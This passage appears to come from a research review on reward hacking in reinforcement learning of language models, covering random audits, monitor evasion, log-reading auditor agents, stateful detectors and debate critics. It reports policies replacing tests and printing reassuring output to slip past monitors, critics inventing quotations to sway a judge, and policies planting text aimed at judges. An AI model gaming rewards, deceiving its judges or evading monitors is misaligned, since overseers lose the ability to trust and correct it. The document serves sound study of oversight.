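A developer could also draw the judge's prompt at random for each call, but new wording may not change the judge's blind spots much. When Yue and Vance told a judge to accept only answers it was certain about, the share of correct answers it rejected rose by less than two percentage points. Liu and colleagues tried to warn their reference judge and failed, which also suggests that rewording the prompt is a weak substitute for using a different judge.

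### Random audits

Some overseers, such as an expert or a panel of expensive models, cost too much to grade every answer but could check a random sample. Economists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one side decides how often to inspect and the other decides whether to cheat.

Let *g* be the gain from an exploit that nobody audits, *L* the penalty for one that the auditor catches, and *a* the share of answers the auditor checks. If the auditor always recognises the exploit, its expected payoff is

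(1 − *a*)*g* − *aL*

and this is zero or less when

*a* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, auditing 10% of answers is enough. Unlike a firm, a policy can respond to the audit rate without knowing or guessing it, because its average reward already includes the penalties.

The auditor must recognise the exploit. If it recognises only a share *d* of the exploits it checks, the condition becomes *ad* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*). An auditor that recognises half of them has to check 20% of answers. One that recognises 5% can't deter the exploit even by checking every answer. An auditor with the same blind spot as the judge never catches the exploit, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

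Dividing by the standard deviation makes audits less effective because it limits how much one penalty can count. In the earlier group of 16, with one exploit and three accepted answers among the other 15, the exploit's advantage is 1.68 if it scores 1 and −3.69 if an audit lowers its score to −9. The negative advantage is only about twice as large as the positive one, so the auditor would have to check 31% of answers to cancel the exploit's gains, compared with 8% without the division. (The figure is 8% instead of 10% because ordinary answers also receive some reward.) A larger penalty would barely help, since no answer in a group of 16 can have an advantage below −3.75.

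### Monitors that err at random

Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with monitors that err at random. They did not test occasional audits, but a monitor that misses a random 10% of exploits is much like a perfect auditor that checks 90% of answers.

Their programming problems had a loophole that let the policy replace the tests meant to check its code. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running at all, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. The real monitors were a large language model and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. For comparison, the researchers built artificial monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct labels. They repeated each experiment ten times.

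Most runs with the real monitors still ended in cheating. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well or better, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. The real monitors' errors had patterns that the policy could learn. For example, cheating programs that came with an explanation or printed reassuring test results were more likely to get past the language model, and such programs became more common during training.

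The inspection formula fits the 90% monitor well. Cheating earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

while an honest attempt earned about 1.25, after allowing for failures and false alarms. By the same arithmetic, cheating would earn 1.4 under the 70% monitor and an honest attempt only 0.65. Randomness keeps a monitor's accuracy from eroding, but the monitor still has to be accurate enough for honesty to pay.

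Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. When penalties were light or the monitor seldom fired, the policy cheated and accepted the penalties. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often but also made evasion more likely. At the strongest setting, in which the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. The four language models used as monitors were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

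A judge's errors may still do damage on the training questions if they never change, even when the policy can't generalise from them. Yue and Vance built a grader that always accepted the same arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions, which the policy had seen several times, but only 35% to 36% on new ones. The policy had memorised individual wrong answers that the grader accepted, without finding a general exploit. A developer who adds random errors on purpose should therefore draw them afresh each time.

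### What randomness does against an attacker

Researchers have studied random selection more thoroughly in image classification, where an attacker slightly changes an input so that a classifier mislabels it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Half the data points lie at 0 and belong to class A. The other half belong to class B and are split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier assigns only points near −1 to class B, and another assigns only points near +1 to it.

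If the defender in this toy example always uses the same classifier, the attacker can make it wrong about every point. If the defender chooses between the two classifiers by coin toss, the attacker has to move each class A point left or right before knowing which classifier will see it, so the move works only half the time. The error rate falls from 100% to 75%. Most of the remaining error comes from class B points, which the attacker moves to 0, where both classifiers are wrong and choosing between them at random doesn't help.

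Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove a more general result for attackers who incur a small penalty for each change. No deterministic classifier is the best defence against every attack, and for any such classifier, some random mixture performs better in the worst case. In a test on small photographs, their mixture was 55% accurate under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a standard defence.

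They chose to draw a classifier at random instead of taking a vote because a majority vote ignores the minority. Voting among judges has the same problem. An exploit that fools three of five judges always passes a majority vote, but passes a randomly drawn judge only 60% of the time.

Sharad, Marson and colleagues (2020) got less encouraging results in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, which tested three defences that randomly alter an image before classifying it. Randomness helped against attackers who knew nothing about the defence, but attackers who knew every detail defeated all three. More randomness did force these attackers to make more attempts or larger changes. In one attack, they searched for a change that works on average over the random alterations.

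Policy training resembles that method, since it reinforces whatever scores well on average over the draws. The policy is weaker than those attackers because it learns only from verdicts and has no access to the judges' weights. But an image attacker has to keep the picture looking almost the same, while a policy can write anything, so the policy has more chances to find something that fools every judge.

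### Noisy and coarse verdicts

A developer could also try to hide information by adding noise to the scores or rounding them. The idea comes from statistics, where reusing test data makes results look better than they are. Suppose a developer has 50 versions of a policy that are each right 60% of the time, and tests them all on the same 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the version with the highest score will appear to be right about 71% of the time, purely by luck.

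*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) shows how to reuse test data safely many times. Its method compares a result on the training data with the same result on hidden test data. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test data. If they differ, it returns the test result with noise added and deducts from a fixed budget of such answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar rule for competitions, which announces a new, rounded score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin.

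Both methods come with guarantees that the reported result will stay close to the result on unlimited fresh data of the same kind. They protect against sampling error, which arises because a test set is finite, but not against a judge's blind spot. If a judge accepts an exploit on 90% of all possible prompts, then an acceptance rate near 90% is the accurate result, and these methods would report it.

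Adding noise doesn't remove the exploit's advantage either. If a developer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, the average score over 500 uses of the exploit is typically off by only about 0.02. Rounding can hide small differences, but policies have learned to exploit many judges that give only an accept-or-reject verdict, the coarsest possible score. Noise and rounding are more useful for protecting a small set of human-graded answers that a developer consults repeatedly to choose between judges or decide when to stop training.

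### Safeguards inside the loop

Critics object more broadly to all of these measures. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about ranking search systems, argues that developers can build anything used in an evaluator into the systems it evaluates. They can train a system against an ensemble as easily as against one judge. Judges from different families were trained on much of the same text, and varying the prompt doesn't change what the model recognises. The essay concludes that only human judgment remains independent of the systems being evaluated, and that every round of evaluation needs fresh human judgments of the current systems.

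The objection is strongest against safeguards that depend on secrecy, such as a hidden prompt, but random drawing doesn't depend on it. In the six-judge example, training makes the exploit rarer even though the rewards reflect the whole pool, because an answer that fools only one judge passes at most a sixth of the time. The objection does apply to exploits that fool most of the pool. Training removes exploits that work on only a few judges and reinforces the rest, so those that survive a long run are likely to be ones that other judges would miss too.

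Human judgment also works as an outside check only if developers don't use it as the reward. Zhou cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them. Likewise, every AI judge a developer adds to the pool makes the reward harder to exploit, but that judge can no longer serve as an outside check. Mahmoud and colleagues kept their three strongest judges out of the reward, which let them tell that most of the weak judge's new gains were false.

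## Giving the overseeing side a record and a trained critic

An overseer that is not part of the reward can also keep a record. Training programs usually log every prompt, answer and score, and anyone who tallies the entries in that log can find faults that aren't visible in any single verdict.

### Counting across cases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. A single goblin is harmless, so a judge that reads only one answer has no reason to mark it down.

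Pooled counts also led OpenAI to the cause. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, although that reward never applied to them.

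The record helped OpenAI only late. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, and it counted the word "goblin" only because a researcher had come across a few uses of it and asked colleagues to include it in a check. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause, so it picked up the pattern too.

A small calculation shows how much a count can reveal. Suppose a pattern normally appears in 1% of answers and an auditor reads 200. The auditor should expect to find two. If the policy hasn't changed, the chance of finding ten or more is

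Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(200 − *k*), summed from *k* = 10 to 200, ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 25,000. Ten cases are therefore strong evidence of a change. A stateless judge that grades the same 200 answers treats the tenth case exactly like the first.

| Share of answers that now show the pattern | Chance of finding ten or more in 200 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 99.6% |

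An auditor who tracks many patterns needs a higher threshold. Checking 1,000 such patterns 40 times during a run means 40,000 comparisons, which would produce one or two false alarms on average. Raising the threshold from 10 cases to 12 cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.04, but the chance of catching a pattern that has reached 5% of answers also falls from 55% to 30%.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, but eight answers to the same prompt are not. Two prompts about folklore could produce ten mentions of goblins without any change in the policy. Taking one answer per prompt is safer. A count also shows only that something has changed. A policy that starts to check its arithmetic will set off the alarm too, so someone still has to decide whether the new habit is bad.

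### An agent that reads the log

Counting requires knowing what to count. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in judges, built an agent to work this out from the log. For each sampled answer, the agent can see the training step, the prompt, the answer, the total score and the marking scheme, but not how much of the score came from the planted bias. It is a language model that can open any part of the log, write its own analysis programs and keep notes on its hypotheses. Typically it compares answers from early and late in the run, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change appears, and narrows down when it began.

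To grade the agent's findings, Wang and colleagues dated each exploit to the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring answers, each smoothed over five steps, had both reached their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations: an average bonus of at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, with a share of at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They used the most common result as the reference date and the earliest and latest as the range.

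| Run | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Monitor that judged each step separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

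The agent flagged all six hacked runs. Its dates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the structure run, where the feature spread so gradually that the reference range covers 142 steps. When the agent ran on a different language model, its errors totaled 167 steps. General-purpose coding agents with the same log also flagged all six runs, but their errors totaled between 198 and 420 steps.

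The monitor in the last column read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, including the policy's written reasoning, and judged each step separately. It missed half the exploits, and a version that also had the scores did no better. This suggests that comparing answers from different steps matters. But the monitor read only 48 answers per run and couldn't choose which ones, so lack of memory may not be the only reason it did worse.

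The agent also read each log after the run had finished, when the exploit was already widespread. Dating an exploit to step 75 in a finished log is easier than detecting it at step 75 while the run is still going. All six runs contained an exploit, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

### Detecting the search itself

Security researchers have dealt with a similar imbalance in image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can still submit thousands of slightly altered copies of a picture and use the returned labels to search for an alteration that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker can draw on every earlier label, while an ordinary classifier keeps no record of the pictures it has already labelled.

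In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) gave the defender a memory too. Their detector stores a compressed version of every image an account submits. For each new image, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier ones and raises an alarm if that average is below a threshold. They set the threshold so the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

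The researchers first tried two standard attacks against the detector. Both succeeded every time, but one took about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, and the other took about 14,700 queries and set off 288. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum because the detector clears its memory after each alarm and needs 50 more pictures before it can raise another. If the operator closes the account at every alarm, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts.

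*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared short fingerprints of pictures across all accounts and detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded.

Similarity is a weaker clue for some other kinds of input. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested earlier detectors on malware classifiers. Attackers can't make tiny changes to a program as they can to a picture, so they add whole features taken from harmless software, and the similarity checks did much worse. Rashid and Such instead combined several signs, including how unusual the submitted programs are and which features they share, and reduced successful evasion by more than 80%.

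Attackers have found ways around a number of stateful defences, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes.

Similarity checks also have a mathematical limit, which Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived. In a simplified version, let *M* be the average distance between two ordinary queries, and let the detector raise an alarm whenever two queries are closer than τ. At most a share *M*/τ of ordinary pairs can be further apart than τ, because otherwise the average distance would exceed *M*. All the other pairs cause false alarms. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the defender therefore needs

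τ ≤ *M*/(1 − α)

The defence works best when ordinary queries differ a lot from one another. If they are 10 apart on average and α is 0.1%, the threshold can be at most about 10. If they are only 1 apart, the threshold can be at most about 1, and an attacker whose queries are 2 apart will never set off the alarm.

Near-duplicate answers are normal in training, because GRPO has the policy write eight or 16 answers to the same prompt. Ordinary users sometimes send near-duplicates too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that harmless queries can be very similar, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection* gives the example of stills from a security camera. A similarity detector attached to a training run would either flag most groups of answers or need a threshold so tight that it caught very little. Answers may also become more alike because the policy is improving and has settled on a method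 that works.

Exploits leave a different trace in a training log. The same feature appears in answers to unrelated prompts, becomes more common over time, and occurs in answers that score higher than the others in their group. OpenAI's goblin investigation and the log-reading agent both looked for signs like these. There is also no account to close, because the developer's own software sends the queries, so a detector is useful if it describes what the judge is wrongly rewarding.

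### Showing the judge its earlier cases

In all of these examples, an auditor or a separate detector holds the record. A developer could instead put earlier cases into the judge's context, so that the judge itself might notice a repeated trick. But earlier cases can sway a judge even when they are irrelevant to the current one.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgments about computer code, forum comments and meals. Each model judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 other items in the same conversation. The earlier verdicts were 90% yes, 90% no, or evenly mixed. Across 84,088 calls, the earlier items changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The shift averaged 13.5 points for the items that models were least sure about and 4.1 points for items that always got the same verdict when judged alone. Five earlier items had as much effect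 as 50.

The direction of the shift is less certain than its existence. Temkit concludes that a history mostly pushes models towards "no", even when the earlier verdicts were balanced. But a follow-up on code review measured the models' probabilities directly and found that every history made "yes" more likely in both small models tested. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because about 7% of replies contained no clear verdict, and under the least favourable assumption about them the effect almost vanishes. Temkit's main recommendation, to judge every item in a fresh context, doesn't depend on the direction of the shift.

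In training, subtracting the group's mean score would cancel any shift that raised or lowered every score in the group equally. If the judge graded all eight answers in one conversation, the shift could vary between answers and would not fully cancel, because the eighth answer would come after seven verdicts and the first after none. The shift would also be larger for borderline answers, where a policy has the most to gain, than for clear ones.

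A bigger problem is that the policy writes the record. If an exploit already fills the log, a judge that consults the log may treat the exploit as normal. A passage addressed to the judge would also stay in its context during later cases, where it might raise the scores of other answers. Ordinary training wouldn't reinforce such a passage for its later effects, since each update depends only on how an answer scored against its own group. But a policy that understood the arrangement could still include such a passage on purpose. A judge with a record could also reciprocate past treatment, which a stateless judge can't do.

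Showing a judge a second answer can make it easier to exploit. Kenton and colleagues asked a judge to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem, hoping that a correct solution would expose a false one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution at a time, because the judge's preference often depended on things other than correctness.

A developer can avoid most of these effects by letting an auditor read the history and passing only a short rule to the judge. Baldo and colleagues' list of penalties works this way, and the judge still grades each answer separately. The policy can influence the rule only through the auditor, but the policy's text can also mislead an auditor that reads it.

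A developer can also keep the auditor's findings out of the reward, so that training never teaches the policy to evade the auditor. That protection weakens if the developer uses the findings to choose between runs. Suppose every run produces a policy that hacks, and the auditor misses the hacking in one run in ten. A developer who keeps restarting until the auditor finds nothing will need ten runs on average and will always end up with a policy that hacks.

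### A critic that trains alongside the policy

A record is useful only if someone reads it and acts on it. The overseeing side can also have the kind of memory the policy has, in weights that change with every verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, a critic has this memory, while the judge's weights stay frozen.

In each episode, a solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, then a critic reads both and writes a short critique. The judge then reads everything and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six votes are in favour, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model plays both roles under different instructions, and roughly half of each batch trains each role. The solver and critic can both reason privately before they write. After training, the developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the debate.

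With a critic, an exploit's acceptance rate depends on both the judge and the critic. Suppose the judge accepts an exploit 90% of the time when nobody objects, but 10% of the time when the critic points it out. Each time the exploit appears, pointing it out raises the critic's expected reward by 0.8. This adds only 0.008 to the critic's average reward if 1% of solutions use the exploit, but 0.32 if 40% do. The critic therefore has little incentive to learn about an exploit until it has spread.

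The critic may also be able to apply what it learns on one problem to others. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards earned from the judge generalized better to unseen problems than rewards earned from true answers. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a critique that exposes a trick on one problem should also work on others.

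The solver and the critic have nothing to gain from colluding. Apart from penalties for format and length, their rewards always add up to 1, so a critic that went easy on the solver would lose exactly what the solver gained. This assumes both are trying to win, but Kenton and colleagues warn that models that were already misaligned could work together to fool the judge.

### What the critic changed

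Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, while *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.63. If the policy learns to get 27 of its 30 wrong answers accepted, the coefficient falls to 0.05, although 68% of the verdicts are still correct.

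This coefficient fell steadily when the policy trained without a critic. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy on unseen problems reached a higher peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining, which probably matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

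The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic runs had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter in the critic runs to keep training stable. Slower learning alone could delay exploitation, although it doesn't readily explain a higher peak.

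To see how long each role kept learning, they matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run. The critic had mostly stopped improving after about 25% of the run and the solver after about 40%. They found no clear cycling, in which a player forgets how to answer an old trick and has to relearn it. A judge retrained only on the latest answers is at risk of such cycling.

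Whether the critic needs training is less clear. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic, which suggests that joint training is essential. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that adding rounds of criticism improved accuracy while optimising the critic added little. Gould and colleagues imitated training by picking the best of many sampled answers instead of updating weights, and that method can't produce behaviour the original model hardly ever shows.

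### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also added the critic to their weakened judge, which couldn't reason before voting and had to keep its replies short. Its verdicts stayed more accurate than they did without a critic, but were much less accurate than the ordinary judge's with one. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critique, closed much of this gap and brought accuracy close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic and no rebuttal. In early tests with the ordinary judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

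The debates were less reassuring than the accuracy. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. The solver did much the same in its rebuttal and accused the critic of various faults. Still, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it saw all three turns.

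Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the players to misbehave. A solver told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction because correct answers earned more reward, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing mistakes throughout training, which made the judge less reliable but hardly affected the solver's accuracy. These were mild tests, since an instruction is much easier to train away than a habit the model has learned.

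### The critic's own exploits

A frozen judge wrongly accepts some answers and wrongly rejects others. Training rewards the solver for finding the first kind of error and the critic for finding the second. In Kenton and colleagues' first runs, which set no limit on the visible length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When a judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions receive almost the same reward, and the small remaining differences may have nothing to do with correctness.

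They fixed this by penalising critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default unless there is some such restriction. The limit can also penalise valid critiques, because a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain. People watching the run had to add the limit, and the signs that prompted them to do so, growing length and a very high win rate, show up only across many debates.

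Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to real mistakes. Early in training it often conceded that the solver was right, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way under a second set of instructions that asked only for the strongest case against the solution.

Kenton and colleagues can accept this because they discard the critic after training. False objections that succeed equally often against all correct answers act like random error and only weaken the training signal. They would do more harm if they succeeded mainly against one valid method, because the solver would learn to avoid that method.

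Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time but put more emphasis on what went wrong. As Kenton and colleagues summarise the results, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up. They used harder problems and more capable models, while the policy in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the policy artificially by cutting its reasoning short.

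The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a trained critic will exploit a weak judge if it can, and Kenton and colleagues saw this whenever they left the critic unrestricted. But the solver's accuracy collapsed in one study and kept rising in the other. A critic's exploits therefore don't always ruin the policy, and nobody has yet shown when they will.

The judge also limits how much a good critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic alone, using true answers, and it learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or seldom changed.

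*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined the same question without any training and identified two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge is from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. The judge's general ability did not predict whether debate would help.

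The second condition is easiest to meet in mathematics, where a judge can redo the step a critic disputes. A counselling reply or a short story may contain nothing definite to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder in such cases to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.
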